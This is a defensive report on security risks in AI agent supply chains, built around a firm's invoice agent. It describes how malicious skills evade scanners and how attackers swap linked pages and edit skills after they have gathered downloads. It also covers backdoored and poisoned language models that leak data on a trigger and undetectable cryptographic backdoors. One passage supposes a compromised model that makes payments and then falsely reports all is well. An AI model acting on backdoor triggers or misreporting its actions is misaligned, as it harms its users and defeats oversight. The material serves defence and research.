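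Another method is to run the component in a sandbox. Liu and colleagues planted fake passwords and keys in each sandbox, so they knew a skill had stolen one if it appeared in outgoing traffic. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and stopped after 60 seconds. Such a test can miss anything that waits for a particular date, a particular file or a second session. When two researchers reviewed 413 suspected skills that the test had not confirmed as malicious, 93% contained code waiting for a condition that never arose in the sandbox. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work.

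None of these methods would reliably stop the update that changed the account number in Ana's skill. A pattern scanner would find nothing suspicious in a string of digits, and a sandbox would record the agent reading an invoice as usual. A reviewing model has the best chance of catching the change, because a general-purpose invoice reader has no obvious reason to contain one company's account number. But even if the model flagged the number, it couldn't verify whether the number was correct.

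### Why the published rates differ

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues classified 26.1% of 31,132 skills as vulnerable. The label covered deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even without malicious intent, because their detector could not distinguish the three. A skill could count as vulnerable for not specifying the exact version of a package. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice.

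The detector was fairly accurate by this broad definition. On a hand-labelled test set, 86.7% of the skills it flagged met the definition, and it flagged 82.5% of all the skills that met it. The false positives and misses nearly cancel out, so if the detector did equally well on the full collection, about 27% of the skills there would meet the definition.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* counted only skills confirmed as malicious. Pattern scanning and a language model reduced 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspects, of which 762 showed at least one warning sign in a sandbox. Two researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. A single actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, had published 54% of the malicious skills, so a rate like this depends heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads.

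The 0.16% rate of malicious skills is a lower bound. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that the first stage cleared. If the share of missed attacks in their sample, 1.9%, holds for all unconfirmed suspects, there were about 80 more malicious skills. The dormant code could be an attack or a feature that nobody used during the test. If all of it were hostile, the rate of malicious skills would be about 4%.

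For *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues checked 3,984 skills on ClawHub with a scanner made by their employer, the security company Snyk. The scanner found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills. The researchers manually confirmed 76 skills (1.9%) as malicious, but they did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged.

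| What counted | Source | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| "Suspicious" verdict from ClawHub's automated review | Koc and colleagues | 37.8% |
| Any malicious, careless or risky pattern | Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 26.1% |
| At least one critical finding from Snyk's scanner | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 13.4% |
| A pattern that strongly suggests malice | Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 5.2% |
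| Malicious, confirmed by hand | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 1.9% |
| "Malicious" verdict from ClawHub's automated review | Koc and colleagues | 0.3% |
| Malicious, confirmed by sandbox test and two reviewers | Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 0.16% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in definitions, and some of the rest comes from which skills were collected. Snyk's data included skills that ClawHub had already removed, which raises the share of malicious ones, while *Agent Skills in the Wild* left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. The meaning of "malicious" can also vary. ClawHub applied that label to a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around bot detection, although the skill might not have harmed the person installing it.

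Many flagged skills also look ordinary when a reviewer sees the project around them. A skill that reads passwords and restarts servers is alarming by itself, but much less so in a well-documented project for managing servers. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that two scanners had both rated as risky and gave a language model excerpts from the surrounding GitHub repository. They used the model to assess whether each skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

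That figure is probably too reassuring. A case counted as suspicious only if the repository looked suspicious, so a hostile skill in a respectable project could go uncounted. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also write convincing documentation. Two reviewers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but that result is compatible with up to about 15% being malicious. Still, it seems clear that most of these flags were false alarms. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports a similar pattern, with 157 confirmed cases among 4,287 suspects.

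### How far scanners agree

Scanners rarely flag the same skills, so a user can seldom draw even some confidence from agreement among them. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, similarly compared three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills. They used VirusTotal along with a pattern scanner (static analysis) and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the access it requests. At least one scanner flagged more than half the skills. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills compared.

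| Scanner | All skills flagged | Flagged among skills ClawHub called clean | Flagged among skills ClawHub called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.8% | 4.4% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged a larger share of the clean skills than of the malicious ones. This makes sense if the malicious skills mostly carried hostile code, which VirusTotal scans for, while SkillSpector checks for excessive access and poor disclosure. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, and a clean verdict. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct because the skill openly uses sensitive access for its stated purpose.

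ClawHub's verdicts are a weak standard for judging the scanners. A language model that had seen the scanners' results produced nearly all of them. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, no scanner had raised a flag, and the verdict came from other information, such as the skill's origin and moderation history.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. When the results are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the sample came, the language-model scanner found 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

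The reviewers flagged any definite concern that warranted a closer look, including risks to privacy, so this does not mean that a quarter of the apparently clean skills were malicious. The pool contained only skills that still matched an archived copy from March, so it provides little evidence about newer or frequently updated ones. Still, the result shows that when scanners agree that a skill is clean, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

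Few users are likely to catch what the scanners miss. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June had neither a star nor a comment. Someone may have read those skills without starring or commenting on them, but a new user can't tell whether anyone did.

### What a passed scan is worth

MalSkillBench better shows how much a scanner's verdict should change a user's mind. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on 3,944 malicious skills, mostly ones they had generated, and 4,000 popular skills they treated as benign. Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 937 of the benign ones. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four but caught 21.6%.

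VirusTotal did far better on the 703 malicious skills collected from the wild, catching 87.9%. Most of those skills led the agent to install known kinds of malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group but only three of the 33 skills that stole passwords or keys in other ways. Its score therefore depends mainly on the methods attackers currently use, and they can change methods if VirusTotal starts to stop them.

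To see what these rates imply, suppose that one skill in 500 is malicious. This lies between the 0.16% from the sandbox study and ClawHub's 0.3%. A user who picks a skill at random then has the following chances, depending on the scanner's verdict:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Chance that a passed skill is malicious | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
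| Sentry, full version | 98.4% | 23.4% | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 120 |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 15.5% | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 90 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 1 in 690 | 1 in 37 |
| VirusTotal, whole benchmark | 21.6% | 0.1% | 1 in 640 | 1 in 3 |
| VirusTotal, wild skills only | 87.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 4,100 | 2 in 3 |

If VirusTotal performs as it did in the benchmark, a pass lowers the odds that a skill is malicious only from 1 in 500 to 1 in 640. A pass from Sentry is much more informative, but a firm that followed its verdicts would reject almost a quarter of the benign skills. The firm would then have to review the rejected skills or do without them.

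The exact odds are open to some doubt. The benign skills had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's four false alarms partly reflect how Guo and colleagues chose the sample. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawHub classed as clean. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't test their skills against the scanner before publishing them, but a competent attacker would.

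### The AIR test

A scanner checks the files that exist on the day of the scan. In June 2026 AIR, the company that later reported Plugin4Shell, tested what happens when the important part of a skill is outside those files. It built a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviews the user about a brand and then designs a web page with Google's tool Stitch. According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), AIR placed the skill in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked it as safe. AIR then changed an outside page that the skill relied on.

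In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked this account against the public traces on GitHub, including the skill's review and the file itself, which was still available in September. The file contains no malicious line. It directs the agent to read the documentation for Stitch's software kit, treat it as "the ground truth", install the kit if it is missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details. This is reasonable advice for a new product whose documentation changes often. But the links at the end of the file lead to a site with Stitch in its name that belonged to AIR, not Google. Whoever controlled that site could decide what the agent installed.

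The payload was harmless and collected only the user's email address. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The GitHub traces support the company's description of how the attack worked, but they can't show how many agents ran the skill.

Hoppe argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the skill. That seems right for scanners that look for hostile text, but a reviewer who compared the link with Google's real address would have found the problem. A registry could also refuse any skill that takes instructions from an outside page. Snyk's scanner already has a category for such skills, which includes 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub and 21% of the malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed. But a ban would also block the many honest skills that work this way. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR has counted more than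 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that draw instructions from unverified outside sources.

### Other ways a skill can change

An outside link can become dangerous without the skill's author intending it. Authors often put made-up web addresses in examples, and somebody else can register those addresses later. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills. The sites were cloaked, meaning they sent only some visitors to a scam, so a scanner that followed the link might reach a harmless page.

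A registry that links to skills instead of hosting them has the same weakness. If an author renames a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository that the registry still points to. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way through seven abandoned repositories. One had 2,032 recorded downloads. The researchers registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out and recommended that registries distribute the files directly.

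The simplest way to get a malicious skill past vetting is to publish a harmless one and edit it later. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs reported a campaign on Skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had many downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect passwords, keys and configuration files and send them out. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That figure counts installations rather than people, and Zenity could not say how many users lost data.

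The campaign also weakens the case for trusting a skill because it is popular. Downloads from when the skill was harmless are not evidence that its current version is safe, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download counts.

### Waiting, re-scanning and removal

Under a *waiting period*, an agent may install only versions that have been public for a minimum time, such as a week. This works well against attacks that others discover quickly. An outside researcher detected the TanStack compromise within half an hour, so even a one-day wait would have protected a firm from the malicious packages.

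However, the waiting period has to restart with every update. A rule based only on the skill's age would have let Zenity's copies through, because they stayed harmless while they gathered downloads. A waiting period can't stop a swap like AIR's, because the skill's version never changes. It also delays repairs, so a firm needs an exception for urgent security fixes. And waiting helps only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime, which is likely for a package with millions of downloads but much less likely for a skill with no comments.

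Registries can do part of that work by scanning again whenever a file changes and regularly afterwards. Holzbauer and colleagues' analysis with repository context cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the model could reuse earlier processing. Checking the 4 million skills on SkillsMP once would therefore cost between about $8,000 and $39,000, which seems manageable. Frequent re-scanning should catch edits like those in the Zenity campaign, if the scanner flags the new text. To catch a swap like AIR's, the scanner would also have to fetch every linked page that can direct the agent, and a cloaked site could still serve it a harmless page.

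A better fix is to remove the need for the outside page. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the registry. The registry can then review the instructions with the rest of the skill, and nobody can change them without publishing a new version. This would be inconvenient for products whose documentation changes every week, but old reviews are also least useful for those products' skills.

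Fast removal limits how many new users a malicious skill can reach. Registries took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but eight of the 76 that Snyk identified were still available on ClawHub when it published its findings. Microsoft and Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but users who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies. Removal would protect those users only if the agent's software checked installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones and stopped running any match.

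### How long a passed check holds

A passed check means that a particular method, applied to particular files on a particular date, found none of the faults it looks for. How strongly this result supports the component's safety depends on the method's error rates, which users can't judge if a registry displays only a green badge. Xiong and Zhang recommend showing which version each scanner examined and whether a person or a program did the review.

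The result of vetting a self-contained skill with fixed dependencies applies as long as the files stay the same, which a firm can confirm by comparing hashes. The result can still turn out to be wrong, because scanners improve and researchers learn about new attacks, so a skill that passed long ago is worth checking again. If a skill installs the latest version of a package, the result covers only the version available on the day of the check. If it takes instructions from a web page, the result may be out of date the next time the agent opens the page.

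Ana's firm could therefore keep using the invoice skill it reviewed, with the same package and text-recognition model, until it had reason to doubt the review. The update with the new account number would need a new review, even if every earlier version had passed. The firm can't review the currency service this way. A month of correct exchange rates is some evidence that the service is reliable, but the agent would still need to compare the next rate with another source before using it to pay an invoice.

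## When the acquired component is a model

Ana's firm can use a hash to confirm that it still has the text-recognition model it reviewed. But the firm learns less from reviewing a model than from reviewing a skill. Somebody who reads the invoice skill can see what it directs the agent to do, and a programmer can trace a software package line by line. A model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, and nobody can tell by reading them how the model will treat a particular invoice. The firm can test the model on a thousand invoices, but this shows only how the model handled those invoices.

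A model may also drive the agent, determining which tools it calls, which of a skill's instructions it follows and when it asks Ana. The currency service, by contrast, only returns a rate, and the agent decides what to do with it. If another company runs the model on its own machines, the firm doesn't even have a file to hash. That company can replace the model, change its standing instructions or run a cheaper, less precise version under the same name.

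### Driver, specialist and relay

The harm a bad model can do depends on its job. A *driving model* chooses the agent's actions, so it can use every permission the agent has. A *specialist model*, such as Ana's text recogniser, does one task when the agent calls it and affects the payment only through its answer. A *relay* is a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, often many of them through one account. It can read every invoice it forwards, substitute a cheaper model for the one the firm is paying for, or alter the reply.

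| Acquired model | What a compromised one could do | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | Order any transfer the payment system allows, then report that all is well | Limits and approvals outside the agent |
| Specialist model | Misread the amount or the account number | A comparison with the firm's own records |
| Relay | Whatever the model it stands in for could do | The same checks, or a direct contract with the company that runs the model |

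To guard against silent changes, the firm can ask for a dated version of a hosted model, if the supplier offers one, and run the same set of old invoices through it every day. Answers can vary from run to run, so the firm should compare error rates over the whole set rather than react to one odd answer. This test would catch a replacement that reads invoices badly in general, but not one that misreads only the invoices of a company outside the set. Asking the model for its name would not reliably reveal a replacement, because a relay can instruct any model to give any name.

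### Model files that run code

Some model files can harm a computer before the model processes any input. Files in Python's "pickle" format, long used to save models, can contain commands that run when somebody loads them. A thief could upload a working text recogniser whose file also contains commands to copy the passwords on the machine. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights, which are numbers, and their labels, so loading them runs no code from the file. Some models also come with their own program code, and a safe format for the weights doesn't make that code safe.

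The firm can treat this like any other software problem, by refusing pickle files and unreviewed code or by loading the model in a sandbox with no passwords and no network connection. These precautions don't change what the model has learned, so a file that is safe to load can still contain a model trained to misread one company's account number.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A *backdoor* in a model is a hidden rule that makes it behave as an attacker wants when its input contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, and so can anyone who later *fine-tunes* it, meaning trains it further on a smaller set of examples. An outsider can also plant one through *data poisoning*, which means getting harmful examples into the training data. The model's supplier may then be honest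 and unaware of the backdoor.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents driven by models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, each containing a backdoor that made the agent leak data through its tools. Triggers of two or three words activated the backdoor more than 96% of the time, and ordinary requests activated it by accident at most about 0.3% of the time. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. At a 0.3% rate, a firm that tried the model on 100 ordinary requests would have about a 74% chance of never activating the backdoor.

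Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the training data, as researchers had assumed. That requirement would make large models very hard to poison. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

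The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

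An attacker could plausibly get 250 pages onto the public web, but the result doesn't show that 250 pages can corrupt a current commercial model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was small by today's standards, and writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than diverting a payment. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data.

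Evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models, and safety training failed to remove them. Those backdoors did not come from poisoned web text, and the models are now several generations old. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) described an attack that later training can strengthen. The attacker picks a trigger phrase that is rare in web text but common in the exercises developers use to improve finished models, so harmless training on those exercises reinforces the planted association. One weakness of the attack is that the short medical phrases the study tried as triggers often set off the behaviour when they shouldn't have. Still, a firm can't assume that further training will remove backdoors from a model it has downloaded.

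### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays another company to train a model that decides on loan applications. The company keeps a secret key and sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and proves that in some settings the bank could not find out, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

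One result shows that a trainer can hide a backdoor in any model if the bank can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. The trainer adds a component that checks whether a few inconspicuous digits of the input form a valid digital signature on the rest. If they do, the component overrides the model's answer. Nobody without the signing key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. However, someone who can read the weights might notice the extra component.

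A stronger result holds even if the bank sees all the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for certain simple networks. One type classifies an input *x* as

*h*(*x*) = sign(*w* · cos(2π(*Gx* + *b*))),

where *G* and *b* are random and training adjusts only *w*. The attacker chooses a secret key *k* and draws the rows of *G* so that they look like ordinary random numbers, but each row multiplied by *k* gives almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every term inside the cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign, and so does the verdict.

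To detect the pattern in *G* without the key, the bank would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). An efficient method for solving it would also solve problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar backdoor for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster of connected points in a random graph.

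AI systems found new attacks on cryptography in the autumn of 2026, so these assumptions are worth rechecking. Anthropic reported a quantum attack on *structured* lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would require far more resources than is practical. Anthropic found no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. CLWE rests on unstructured lattices, so that assumption still stands. The assessment doesn't cover the hidden-cluster problem.

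The security of digital signatures is less settled. Martin (2026) reported in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that Google's browser would stop trusting website certificates signed with P-256, a very common algorithm, from March 2027. Google didn't explain why it singled out P-256. According to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026), the two companies then said that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind a recent US government warning, but they will not publish their methods. Even a complete break of P-256 would leave the theorem intact, because an attacker could use any other secure signature scheme. The break would do more harm to defenders who sign their models with P-256, since a forger could then sign altered files.

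The lattice-based backdoor has a different weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as good as those the key provides, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power. They built a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The key holder can make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, this advantage grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*). As *n*/*m* grows, the backdoored and honest networks also become harder to tell apart, even with unlimited computing power.

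*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building the lattice-based backdoor with two standard Python libraries and no special equipment. Statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones. But none of these constructions fits the kind of language model that drives Ana's agent. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), a method that does cover language models is still impractical. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to modern image classifiers, which have more in common with Ana's text recogniser.

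Backdoors from poisoned data are easier to study after the fact. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker influences a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger. The proof is simple: the attacker's training procedure learned that rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The defender needs the model's weights and a good collection of inputs, some that set off the backdoor and some that don't. A firm would rarely have those before an incident, so the result is more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for preventing one.

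### How well detectors work

Several recent detectors work very well on the backdoors their designers tested. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, then watches for prompts that activate whatever the fine-tuning changed most. On eleven snapshots from three training runs, it flagged every prompt that contained the trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. A competing detector, set to allow 2% false alarms, caught none of the triggered prompts in eight of the eleven snapshots.

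*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) tests a method for finding backdoors before anyone uses the model. The method flagged every backdoored model in the study, all of them small, but also flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than usual. After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. This result is encouraging, but zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 39%. For one family of models, the threshold for flagging depended on a single clean example.

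*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers language models that fill in a text in any order instead of from left to right. Its detector, set to allow 5% false alarms, wrongly flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of prompts on clean models. If Ana's agent handled 200 invoices a month, that would mean 10 to 15 false alarms, compared with one or two at the rates in *Watch the Weights*. The difference matters because people soon stop reading alarms that are nearly always false.

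The two methods that compare weights detect only changes made by fine-tuning, so they would miss a backdoor that was already in the original model, such as one introduced through poisoned web text. They also can't examine a hosted model or anything behind a relay, because the firm doesn't have the weights. None of the published rates measures a detector's performance against an attacker who had tested the backdoor on it beforehand.

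### Copies, descendants and reused names

A model's *lineage* is the series of models it descends from. Anyone can fine-tune an open model and upload the result under a new name, and the next person can do the same. A backdoor may survive each step, so the firm is relying on everyone who trained an ancestor of its model. The firm also needs to know the lineage to use a detector that compares a model with its original.

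The usual source of information about a model is its *model card*, a document in which the uploader describes the model's training, intended uses and test results. The card is only as reliable as the uploader. If it names a parent model, a firm can confirm the claim by comparing the two models' weights, because light fine-tuning changes them only slightly. The comparison doesn't show what data either model was trained on.

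Names are even weaker evidence. An address on a model hub usually consists of an account name and a model name. If a hub lets people register abandoned account names, a stranger could take over a model's address, as with the 121 exposed skills on GitHub. Pinning the model to a commit hash and checking the download against it keeps an agent from accepting a substituted model.

A signature on a model, as on any other component, shows only that the holder of a key signed the files. The supplier may have signed a poisoned model in good faith, because the poison came in with the training data. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could prove who trained a model by planting a backdoor and later revealing the backdoor's key, which nobody else could efficiently produce. The key would identify the trainer even if someone had renamed the files, though only for the restricted class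 of networks their theorem covers.

### The model as an insider

If tests can't establish that a model is sound, the firm can plan for the possibility that it isn't. Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, argues for this in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He says companies give models access to sensitive data and important actions but can't trace a model's behaviour to its weights or training data, and that a supplier's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility. He concludes that they should treat a model like a powerful employee, who may be perfectly loyal but could make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

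Controls on what the model can see and do therefore belong outside the model, where it can't alter them. Nadella says companies should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and that an authorised person should be able to stop it mid-task. Every important action should leave a record that the model can't tamper with, and no model should verify its own work. He also wants models to show their reasoning, but doesn't think companies can depend on it, because it may not be the reasoning the model actually used.

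Microsoft sells security software to companies, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound, and its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded from the mathematics, similarly, that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. They called for defences that work without detecting it.

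A good track record justifies less trust in a model than in an employee. A manager gives a new bookkeeper more freedom after a year of good work, partly because a dishonest one would probably have slipped up by then and because the bookkeeper has a job to lose. A backdoored model can work faultlessly for a year because its trigger has not appeared in its input. Its record is good evidence that it rarely makes ordinary mistakes but almost no evidence that it has no backdoor. Thousands of firms may also use the same model, and one published trigger could make it act against all of them on the same day.

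Using a second model to check the first helps only if the two are likely to fail separately. If both were built from the same open model, they may have inherited the same backdoor, and the checker could approve payments it should stop. A firm following Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model therefore needs to know what both models were built from. For a payment, a plain comparison with the firm's supplier records is better, because a trigger phrase can't affect it.

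The insider view also suggests how much *decision authority* a model should have, meaning the right to settle a matter without asking anyone. A firm can let a model decide alone if the firm could bear the worst choice the model could make, or if something outside the model would catch a bad one. Ana's firm set its 500-euro limit with occasional mistakes in mind. A compromised driving model could make two hundred payments of 480 euros in an afternoon, 96,000 euros in total, without exceeding that limit. The firm also needs a daily limit that the payment system enforces and the model cannot raise.

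## Delegation that narrows at each step

A daily limit on payments caps the firm's losses, but Ana's agent delegates some of the work. It passes each invoice to the skill, which gets an exchange rate from an outside service. The skill and the service each need some access, but less than the agent has.

*Delegation* is a grant of limited authority for a purpose, and it doesn't require trust. The firm can give a small job to a supplier it has doubts about, because the limits on the supplier's authority also limit the damage it can do. The firm can also trust its auditor completely without giving the auditor authority to make payments.

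Delegation also differs from impersonation, in which the agent logs in with Ana's own password and gets all of her access. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal this way. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and opens every record, including a video assessment that the agent can't process because it reads only text. The doctor overlooks a standard note saying that the agent did not use all the information, and may choose the wrong treatment. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

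Splitting up a task differs from delegating it. A programmer can divide invoice handling into ten steps without giving anyone new access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats dividing work as delegation only when it also assigns authority and responsibility.

### Attenuation along Ana's chain

Number the parties in a chain from 0, and let P(n) be the set of permissions that party n holds for the task. *Attenuation* is the rule that

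P(n+1) ⊆ P(n),

so each party can pass on some or all of what it received, but nothing more. If every link follows the rule, the last party's permissions lie within the first party's, however long the chain is. Each grant also has an expiry time and a purpose. A later grant must not outlast the one it came from, and its purpose must fall within the earlier one.

| n | Party | May read | May pay | Grant ends | Purpose |
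|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firm | All its records | Any amount it has | Never | Running the business |
| 1 | Agent | Ana's mailbox | Up to 500 euros per invoice | When the firm withdraws it | Handling Ana's invoices |
| 2 | Skill | One invoice | Nothing | When that invoice is done | Finding the payment details |
| 3 | Currency service | One currency code | Nothing | After one request | Returning a rate |

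Enforcing the smaller set of permissions in the skill's row takes some engineering, because a skill normally shares the agent's whole session. The agent's software has to run the skill in a separate helper that can open only the one invoice. The helper returns the payee, the amount and the account number, and the main agent makes the payment.

Software can easily compare two expiry dates or check that an invoice is in the mailbox, but checking that one purpose falls within another is much harder. South and colleagues therefore distinguish *resource scoping*, which limits the files and tools an agent can use, from *task scoping*, which limits what it should do with them. They recommend resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language, so the limits hold even if somebody tricks the model.

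An agent can also follow the rule but choose a plan that needs more access than the task does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the report could be prepared with fewer. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look first for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and to request more only if it finds none. Under this approach, Ana's agent should prefer a text recogniser on the firm's own machine to a hosted one that receives every scan.

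### What an access token expresses

Many online services handle delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service access to another without sharing a password. In South and colleagues' example, a calendar service reads the user's itinerary from an airline. The user agrees once, and the calendar receives an *access token* to present with its requests. The token lists *scopes*, which are named kinds of access such as reading itineraries, and can keep working while the user is offline.

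A token therefore records the user's consent to certain kinds of access by one application. That suits a calendar, whose developers know in advance what it will need. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that it suits agents less well because an agent may come up with an action that nobody listed when the user agreed. An agent may also pass part of its work to a second agent, which passes part of that to a third, and they note that OAuth's designers did not plan for such chains. If a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to act for a developer, the system needs several nested tokens, and the contents of each stay fixed when circumstances change. MCP requires the newer OAuth 2.1, but Ibrahim and Li find that it treats delegation and scopes in the same way.

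Scopes can also be too coarse. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a general credential for sending mail. Once the mail service confirms that the credential is genuine, it will deliver any text to anyone. Each component has followed its own rules, but the credential omits the user's limits on recipient and content. Asking the user to confirm each message would restore those limits, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without properly reviewing them.

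### Credentials for agents

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, with three linked tokens:

- The *ID token* identifies the user. Existing login systems already issue these.
- The *agent-ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token*, which the user signs, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when.

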